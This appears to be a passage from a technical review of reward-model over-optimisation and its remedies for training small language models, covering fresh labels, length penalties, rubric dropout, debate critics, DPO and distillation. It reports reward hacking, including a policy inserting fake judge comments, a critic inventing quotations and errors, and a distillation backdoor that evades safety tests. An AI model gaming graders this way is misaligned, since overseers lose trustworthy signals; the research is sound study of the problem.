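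For one group of methods, the researchers improved the reward model only by changing its prompt. After every 50 training steps, the expert graded about 100 of the policy's stories. If the average score had fallen significantly, the researchers paused training, collected new feedback on the policy's current stories, used it to write a new grading rubric and then resumed training. For the other group, they fine-tuned the reward model on the expert's written feedback and scores, and repeated this every 500 or 800 steps without waiting for over-optimisation.

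| Reward model | Expert labels used for training it | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the expert's instructions | None | 8% |
| Prompted with a rubric, revised during training | About 3,000, including checks | Up to 35% |
| Fine-tuned, smallest budget | 3,000, then 1,500 per round | About 80% |
| Fine-tuned, middle budget | 9,000, then 4,500 per round | About 80% |
| Fine-tuned, largest budget | 20,000, then 10,000 per round | 100% |

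Ye and Benton say that the largest budget used a third as many labels as direct training, and the smallest used as little as a twentieth. If direct training took about 150,000 labels, as their other ratios imply, the two budgets were roughly 50,000 and 7,500 labels.

Rubric revisions after the first brought little further gain. Over-optimisation was hard to reverse once it had happened, and a new prompt usually couldn't restore the initial agreement between the reward model and the expert. This favours refreshing the reward model before the reference score falls.

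Fresh labels did not prevent over-optimisation when the reward model output only a number. Ye and Benton trained one on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as the largest budget. Each update restored its agreement with the expert, but the policy over-optimised within 200 steps every time. Liu and colleagues also found that learning from the grader's reasoning mattered more than matching its grades. Most of the benefit seems to come from the written feedback, since a reward model trained on the feedback without the scores did as well as one trained on both.

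Labelling stories on which a prompted reward model was inconsistent, or disagreed with the expert, was no more useful than labelling random ones. A developer can therefore start with random samples of the policy's current outputs.

The researchers ran each method only once or twice, and the runs with smaller budgets became unstable in later rounds. The expert supplied both the labels and the reference score, so the experiment measures only reward-model error. If people provided the new labels, the same schedule could reduce grader error too. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes smaller, more frequent updates to the reward model that also use information from inside the policy.

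### Controlling length and format

When a developer knows that the scoring overrates length, the simplest remedy is to adjust the reward directly. This works whether the bias came from the grader or the reward model.

A fixed limit would penalise questions that need long answers, so newer methods compare the answers to the same prompt. A simple version is

$$r_i'=r_i+\lambda\,\frac{\bar\ell-\ell_i}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

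where $\ell_i$ is the length of answer $i$, $\bar\ell$ is the average length in the group, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adjustment. With $\lambda=0.5$, it changes the order of these four answers:

| Words | Original score | Adjustment | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 7.1 | −0.3 | 6.8 |
| 200 | 6.9 | +0.1 | 7.0 |
| 250 | 6.4 | 0 | 6.4 |
| 150 | 6.0 | +0.2 | 6.2 |

The 200-word answer overtakes the 400-word one because it is half as long and nearly as good. The shortest answer is too weak to benefit much.

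NVIDIA used a group-relative adjustment of this kind for the model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), and added a bonus for brevity that only high-quality answers could receive. This reduced verbosity by 30% without lowering accuracy. The model uses 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters for each token, so it is small only in the computation it needs. The reward came from a model with 235 billion parameters, which wrote out its judgements.

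This mainly lowered running costs. It did not clearly reduce reward hacking, because most of the extra length was in the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model was not given and so could not score.

Length penalties can also have too much effect. If a reward model gives all four answers in a group almost the same score, the length adjustment determines which one ranks highest. Dividing by the group's standard deviation then scales that small difference up to a full-sized update, so the policy learns mainly to be brief. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026), a report on a small conversational model, describes tightening and loosening the length controls in cycles, which improved accuracy while keeping answers short.

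*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) proposes multiplying the reward by a factor that depends on length. A worthless answer with a reward of zero then gains nothing from being short. The method needs a scale on which zero means a worthless answer, because multiplying a negative score by a small factor would raise it. It therefore suits numeric grades better than scores learned from preferences.

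Formatting is harder to measure than length, and a policy that is no longer rewarded for long answers may start using more headings and bold text. A developer could remove this formatting before the reward model scores an answer, as long as the task doesn't need it. Controlling for length and formatting doesn't help against reward-model flaws that nobody has identified yet.

### Changing the criteria during training

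*Rubric Dropout* proposes a remedy that doesn't require knowing the flaw in advance. At every training step, it removes a random share of the criteria from each prompt's rubric and calculates the reward from the rest. All answers to a prompt are graded on the same criteria at that step, so their scores remain comparable.

Randomly dropping criteria from the score is meant to make shortcuts less reliable. Suppose two answers each score four points above their group's average. One gets all four from a single criterion, such as "well organised", and the other gets one point from each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers keep two points on average. But the first keeps either four points or none, while the second usually keeps between one and three, so the policy gets a steadier signal from answers that are good in several ways. The researchers offer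 this as an intuition and have not shown that it explains their results.

They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference.

| Policy and subject | Best score: no dropout, 30%, 50% | Average late score: no dropout, 30%, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2, 30.9, 31.5 | 28.2, 29.2, 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5, 69.4, 69.8 | 50.4, 56.8, 57.4 |
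| 4B, medical | 27.9, 28.0, 28.8 | 23.2, 23.9, 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2, 62.6, 63.4 | 41.6, 47.0, 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8, 20.1, 19.8 | 16.3, 18.0, 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3, 53.6, 52.3 | 34.4, 36.8, 37.8 |

In every case, at least one level of dropout improved the late scores (averages over steps 400 to 600), by up to three points in medicine and seven in science. Dropout also lowered the overclaim fraction. However, removing 60% of the criteria slightly lowered the medical score of the 8-billion-parameter policy.

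Dropout barely changed most of the best scores, and the late scores still fell well below them. On science, the 8-billion-parameter policy without dropout reached 67.5 at its best checkpoint, while the same policy with 50% dropout averaged 57.4 late in training. Stopping at the best checkpoint therefore helped more than dropout. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't measure quality well enough to find that checkpoint.

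Dropout is less effective when a rubric states the same requirement twice, as rubrics often do. With 50% dropout, two near-duplicate criteria are both removed only 25% of the time, so the policy can usually still earn the reward. Grouping similar criteria and removing each group together raises the chance that both are removed to 50%. The researchers report that this version, called Block Dropout, further improved the reference scores at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most, which is roughly the opposite approach, produced a lower score late in training than leaving the rubric unchanged.

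The grader scored the answers directly in these experiments, so the results concern grader error. Dropout makes some of the grader's mistakes harder to exploit, but it doesn't correct them and can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. A developer could use dropout with a reward model that scores each criterion separately, but not with one that gives only an overall score.

### An opposing critic

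A grader may miss an error that it would recognise if someone pointed it out. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a critic to point out errors in solutions to difficult mathematics problems. The policy, acting as the solver, writes a solution. A second copy of the policy, instructed to act as the critic, argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model, the judge, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the remaining share. Training improves the solver and critic together, while the judge stays fixed.

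The policy was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it was not small. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them for training only in a comparison run.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. This was a modest gain of two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues considered what happened afterwards more important. With the judge alone, the verdicts became less and less reliable and accuracy fell, whereas adding a critic kept the verdicts reliable for much longer and accuracy close to its peak.

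Without a critic, the policy learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. With a critic, the policy did not insert them, but it still took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but leave little room to explain a subtle mistake. With a deliberately weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and errors. Letting the solver reply to the critique made that judge more reliable, though the solver's replies became aggressive.

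Two simpler alternatives failed. Showing the judge two solutions at once sped up reward hacking, which fits Tripathi and colleagues' finding that style affects comparisons more than scores given to each answer separately. In preliminary runs, using a critic that did not learn during training worked no better than using no critic.

Debate addresses grader error but slows training. Half of each batch goes to training the critic, and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, so the policy took longer to reach its peak. It is unclear whether a model with 8 billion parameters or fewer could write critiques good enough to help. Open-ended tasks may also be harder, because the critic can't always point to a definite mistake.

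### Choosing among the measures

For a small policy and a learned reward model, the evidence is strongest for using fresh labels, especially if the reward model learns from written feedback. A length adjustment takes little enough effort to add whenever answers get longer without improving. An ensemble makes most sense when the labels are noisy and a larger reward model isn't feasible. Each of these measures can leave some of the grader's errors in place, so an outside reference is still needed.

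| Measure | Error it addresses | Evidence on small policies | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Reward-model error that the members don't share | Clear gains with policies of about 1 billion parameters, but shared errors remained | Several reward models to train and run |
| Bayesian non-negative reward model | Reward-model error, especially reliance on surface features | Less length bias, but weak evidence of better 8-billion-parameter policies | Little extra computation |
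| Fresh labels | Reward-model error on current outputs, and grader error if people supply the labels | About 80 to 100% of the possible gain for one 8-billion-parameter policy on one task | Roughly 7,500 to 50,000 labels, and repeated training of the reward model |
| Length adjustment | Overrating of length by the grader or the reward model | 30% less verbosity in a model that uses 3.2 of its 31.6 billion parameters at a time | Almost none, apart from tuning |
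| Rubric dropout | Grader error that the policy exploits through particular criteria | Late scores up to seven points higher with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, but little change in most best scores | Almost none if the developer already uses rubrics |
| Opposing critic | Grader error that a critic can point out | None from this experiment, which used a larger policy | Slower training, and critiques to write and judge |

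## Choosing between a reward model and its alternatives

A developer can sometimes avoid the work of fresh labels, ensembles and critics by leaving out the reward model. The larger model can instead grade every output during training, label pairs of answers that the small model learns from directly, write answers for the small model to copy, or score the small model's answers token by token. When a program can check the answers, the developer may not need the larger model.

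### Grading every output during training

Lee and colleagues first compared AI labels with human ones. On helpful dialogue, human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the starting model 63% of the time, compared with 64% for the policy trained on human labels. On harmless dialogue, they rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels and 64% for the starting model. These results and the near-tie on summaries make AI labels at least a fair substitute for human labels on these tasks. Training on a mix of the two did no better than training on human labels alone.

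They then tested whether the reward model was necessary by using the smallest PaLM 2, which was the same size as the policy, as the grader in two runs. In one, they trained a reward model on its preferences. In the other, it scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and its expected score was the reward.

| Source of the reward | Preferred to starting model, summaries | Preferred to starting model, helpful dialogue |
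|---|---|---|
| Reward model, labels from the largest PaLM 2 | 71% | 63% |
| Reward model, labels from the smallest PaLM 2 | 68% | Not tested |
| Direct scores from the smallest PaLM 2 | 74% | 66% |

When evaluators compared the two policies trained with the small grader, they preferred the one trained on direct scores 60% of the time. In helpful dialogue, the grader and the starting policy were the same checkpoint, so the model improved by learning from its own scores.

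Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons for direct scoring's advantage. It avoids the error introduced by training a reward model to copy the grader, and it avoids the reward model going stale as the policy's answers drift away from the data the reward model was trained on. A prompted grader doesn't go stale in this way because it isn't trained on such a dataset.

But the comparison also replaced preferences with scores. The smallest PaLM 2 had such a strong position bias that many of its preference labels carried almost no information. Some of the gain may have come from scoring answers one at a time, and the gain might be smaller with a larger grader that has less position bias. Using scores directly also does not remove the grader's errors, as the failed runs on school mathematics showed.

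The main obstacle is cost. A run of 1,000 steps with 1,024 answers per step produces 1,024,000 answers. Lee and colleagues' figure of six cents a pair covered two calls, so at about three cents a call, grading every answer once would cost roughly $31,000. Labelling 30,000 pairs in both orders takes 60,000 calls and costs $1,800. Those are 2023 prices, and a scoring prompt can be shorter than a comparison prompt, but neither affects the ratio of 17 calls to 1. Two more trial runs would triple the grading cost and leave the labelling cost unchanged. With a rate limit of 500 calls a minute, the grading alone would also take 34 hours per run.

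Comparing answers in pairs takes far more grader calls than scoring each answer separately. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a reward model with 235 billion parameters to compare every pair among 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 comparisons per prompt. At that rate, the run above would need 7.7 million comparisons. The method was practical for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* partly because this stage of training lasted only about 30 steps. Even when the grader scores each answer separately, direct grading takes fewer calls than labelling 30,000 pairs only if the developer's runs total fewer than about 59 steps.

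A cheaper grader changes these cost calculations, and it need not be much stronger than the policy. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) similarly argues for training a weak model on a small labelled set and having it label the rest of the data.

### Training on the pairs directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the labelled pairs and skips both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. The exact solution to the usual objective multiplies each of the starting model's probabilities by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$. Turning this round, any policy implies a reward of $\tau\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, plus a constant for each prompt. Putting that reward into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels the constant and gives

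$$-\log\sigma\!\Big(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\Big)$$

where the grader preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$. The policy writes nothing during training, and the grader does its work once.

Training directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, doesn't prevent over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on preferences between summaries. They used DPO and two related losses, each with seven values of the KL coefficient, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the policies moved further from their starting models (larger $d$), win rates rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted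 these curves well, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well.

With weak limits on how far they could move from the starting model, the 6.9-billion-parameter policies did best after about a quarter of one pass through the data, then declined. The smallest policy moved furthest, began to over-optimise almost at once and relied most on length. A length correction didn't solve the problem. IPO, a related loss, did better. It aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever wider one, and the largest policy trained with it showed little or no decline.

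DPO has no separate reward model scoring unfamiliar text, so the cause must be somewhat different. Its loss depends only on the relative probability of two answers, so it can fall while both become less likely, as long as the worse one's probability falls faster. The lost probability goes to other answers, and the data don't determine which. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers and two contradictory labels, one preferring the first answer to the second and one the reverse. A policy that splits its probability evenly between the first two answers minimises the loss, but so does one that always writes the ungraded third answer.

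A developer using DPO should therefore save several checkpoints within the first pass and compare them on an outside reference. The policy's implied reward is a poor guide because, among policies of the same size, its accuracy in ranking pairs had no clear relation to the win rate.

### Copying a stronger model's answers

The larger model can also write an answer for the small model to copy. This may cost less than a preference, because the grader has to process two answers before choosing one. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that copying would have achieved most of what developers had credited to AI feedback.

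Many public pipelines at the time first trained the small model to copy answers from GPT-3.5, then trained it on preferences from GPT-4. The second stage brought large gains, but it was also the first to use GPT-4, so the gains might have come from GPT-4 being a better source than GPT-3.5 rather than from the use of preferences.

To separate the two, Sharma and colleagues kept the prompts fixed. They trained some models to copy GPT-4's answers to every prompt. They trained others to copy GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then used DPO to train them on GPT-4's preferences for the other 90%. For most base models, adding the preferences raised the win rate by more than ten points over copying GPT-3.5. But copying GPT-4 did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers for the first stage, training on its preferences added little or nothing. Results were similar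 with Claude as the teacher and grader. The test should have favoured preferences, since the same model labelled the training pairs and judged the final answers with the same prompt.

Their explanation is that training on preferences can only reinforce answers that appear in the data. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, the teacher's typical answer ranked near the 80th percentile and the student's near the 40th. Training on preferences between the student's answers improved the student, but copying the teacher improved it more.

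Sharma and colleagues' argument is convincing for the pipelines they tested, but it doesn't cover every use of AI feedback. They trained on a fixed set of pairs, whereas reinforcement learning keeps sampling new answers. If one in 20 of a student's answers beats the teacher's usual standard, a group of 64 contains at least one such answer 96% of the time. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that AI feedback may work well when the data include enough good answers and the labels are accurate.

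Lee and colleagues also found gains that a stronger grader can't explain. Their policies improved with a grader of the same size, and in one case with the starting checkpoint itself as the grader. Human evaluators confirmed the gains.

Later evidence also shows that a learned reward can improve on copying alone when both use the same teacher. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts. Some students only copied these answers, while others copied them for one pass and then trained with GRPO against a discriminator, a reward model that learns to score the teacher's answer above the student's. GPT-4o scored the students' answers to held-out prompts, on which the teacher got 51.7.

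| Student | Before training | Copying only | Copying, then the discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

Every student shows extra gains, though they are small, from 0.5 to 1.6 points. In almost every set of comparisons, human annotators also preferred the discriminator-trained models more than half the time. Copying generalised less well, and it lowered the scores of all three Qwen students on Dolly, a separate set of instructions.

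The same experiment shows the effect of staleness. The discriminator normally learned from the student's newest answers at every step, and training stayed stable for thousands of steps. When the researchers trained it in advance and froze it, the student was exploiting it after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) adds that the reward depends on which of the student's answers the discriminator learns from, and proposes persistent comparisons to stabilise the reward.

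This only partly answers Sharma and colleagues. The discriminator rewards resemblance to GPT-5-Chat, and no model graded the answers for quality during training. The experiment supports the narrower claim that a refreshed reward can beat copying alone.

Copying another model's outputs also has problems. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin et al., 2025) found that students can over-fit an imperfect teacher when they train on a fixed set of outputs. Generating new data during training reduced this, mainly because the data were more varied. A comment under the forum post *why does off model sft degrade capabilities* reports that DPO on another model's outputs avoided the loss of ability that copying can cause, but could teach a narrower range of behaviour.

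### Scoring every token the student writes

A student that only copies never practises recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation has the student write the answer, after which the teacher reads it and calculates how probable it would have found each token. The reward for token $y_t$ is

$$A_t=\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is $\ln 0.1$, or −2.3. If the student gave 0.3 and the teacher gives 0.6, it is +0.69. On average, this reward is the negative of the student's KL divergence from the teacher. The method is therefore the familiar KL penalty with the teacher in place of the starting model and no other reward.

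On-policy distillation gives a much denser signal than one score for a whole answer. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is zero because they melt. A student model with 4 billion parameters treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the phrases that began this line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from what came before.

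The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares distillation with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter student. Thinking Machines Lab ran a similar distillation, and Yang, Liu and colleagues compared distillation with training against their large reward model.

| Source and test | Before | After on-policy distillation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
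| *Qwen3 Technical Report*, AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 74.4% (1,800 GPU hours) | 67.6% (17,920 GPU hours) |
| Thinking Machines Lab, AIME 2024 | 60% | 70% (about 150 steps) | Not run |
| Yang, Liu and colleagues, Arena-Hard, hard prompts | 71.5 | 85.5 (52 steps) | 80.7 (160 steps) |
| Yang, Liu and colleagues, Arena-Hard, creative writing | 40.6 | 71.0 (52 steps) | 71.2 (160 steps) |

In the Qwen3 comparison, the share of AIME problems that the student solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 90.0% after reinforcement learning and rose to 93.3% after distillation. This suggests that distillation added new abilities, while reinforcement learning mostly made the student more reliable at what it could already do.

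Only the Arena-Hard comparison involves a reward model, and it doesn't show that distillation can replace one. One of the three teachers was a copy of the same model that Yang, Liu and colleagues had already trained against the reward model. Distillation transferred the result quickly, but only after that slower training had been done. If that teacher had learned to exploit the reward model, the student would probably have learned the same behaviour.

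Thinking Machines Lab calls the distillation reward "unhackable", in the sense that a low KL divergence always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. This removes reward-model error, but the teacher's faults can still pass to the student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which researchers gave a teacher a hidden harmful behaviour and included its trigger in the training prompts. The student learned the behaviour but also got better at refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the behaviour.

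Distilling from a stronger teacher doesn't always help. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used a 7-billion-parameter model to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter student that reinforcement learning had already improved. The teacher scored slightly higher than the student, but the student fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning, just as it did when its own earlier version was the teacher. Distillation worked when the teacher reasoned similarly to the student and had learned something the student hadn't. Some failing runs were rescued by having the student copy some of the teacher's answers before distillation. They also found that the training signal becomes less reliable towards the end of long outputs.

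The teacher needs a modest amount of compute because it only processes the student's text and doesn't generate any. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), replacing one 4-billion-parameter teacher with three models, one of them twice that size, lengthened a training step only from 868 to 1,043 seconds.

A bigger obstacle is that the method needs the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, and a hosted model may return only its own text. The usual version also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens, although *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends the method across model families. If the teacher returns only text, a developer can instead use a discriminator, as Ye, Dong and colleagues did, or checklists built from the teacher's answers, as in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

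### Checking the answer automatically

In the school mathematics experiments, rewarding true correctness improved the larger policy, while none of the prompted graders produced a detectable gain.

Yang, Liu and colleagues used automatic checks for several kinds of task. For instruction-following, a program verified requirements such as keeping a response under 200 words. For code, they gave full reward if the program passed its tests and none otherwise, partly to avoid reward hacking. The training set had about 3,500 prompts because they kept only difficult problems with strong tests.

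Checks can still take a lot of computation. Each step of the code training ran 2,048 programs, which took 427 seconds on 384 processor cores, or about 80 core-seconds per program. Checks can also miss much of what makes an answer good. An answer can meet a word limit and be useless, and Yang, Liu and colleagues found that training on instruction-following could lower scores for general helpfulness. They placed that stage first so that later training against the reward model could restore helpfulness.

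Most of the training examples for software repair lacked an environment in which tests could run, so gpt-oss-120b graded the repairs directly. The share of problems solved on SWE-bench Verified, which is scored by running tests, rose from 41.9% to 44.3% with one set of tools and from 49.8% to 50.8% with another. The gains are small, but because they were measured with tests, they are better evidence for direct grading than a language model's approval would be.

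### When a learned reward is worth the trouble

| Method | What the larger model does | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Grades a fixed set, plus new samples at each refresh | Copying errors, staleness and grader error |
| Direct grading | Grades every output in every run | Grader error and cost |
| DPO | Labels a fixed set of pairs | Grader error, and drift towards answers outside the data |
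| Copying | Writes a fixed set of answers | The teacher's faults, and no practice at recovering from mistakes |
| On-policy distillation | Reads every output and supplies token probabilities | The teacher's faults, and limited gains beyond its ability |
| Automatic check | Nothing | Whatever the check leaves out |

A developer should use an automatic check for any part of the task that has one. For the rest, training the student on a strong model's answers is a sensible first step. On-policy distillation is a good second step if a compatible teacher with open weights already does the task well. Either may be enough, but both become less useful as the student approaches the teacher's level. Grades from a larger model can still help then if that model recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them.

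A reward model makes sense if the developer has many outputs to score, either in one long run or over many trial runs, and the grader is too expensive or too tightly rate-limited to score them all. For a run of 50 steps with a cheap grader, direct grading is simpler and avoids relying on a stale reward model. For a run of a thousand steps graded by a large hosted model, a reward model is probably the only affordable way to score every output.

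The developer also needs to be able to refresh the reward model, which means keeping access to the grader throughout the project and reserving part of the labelling budget for the policy's later outputs. Otherwise, DPO with frequent checkpoints, or a short run against a fixed reward model, is probably the better choice.
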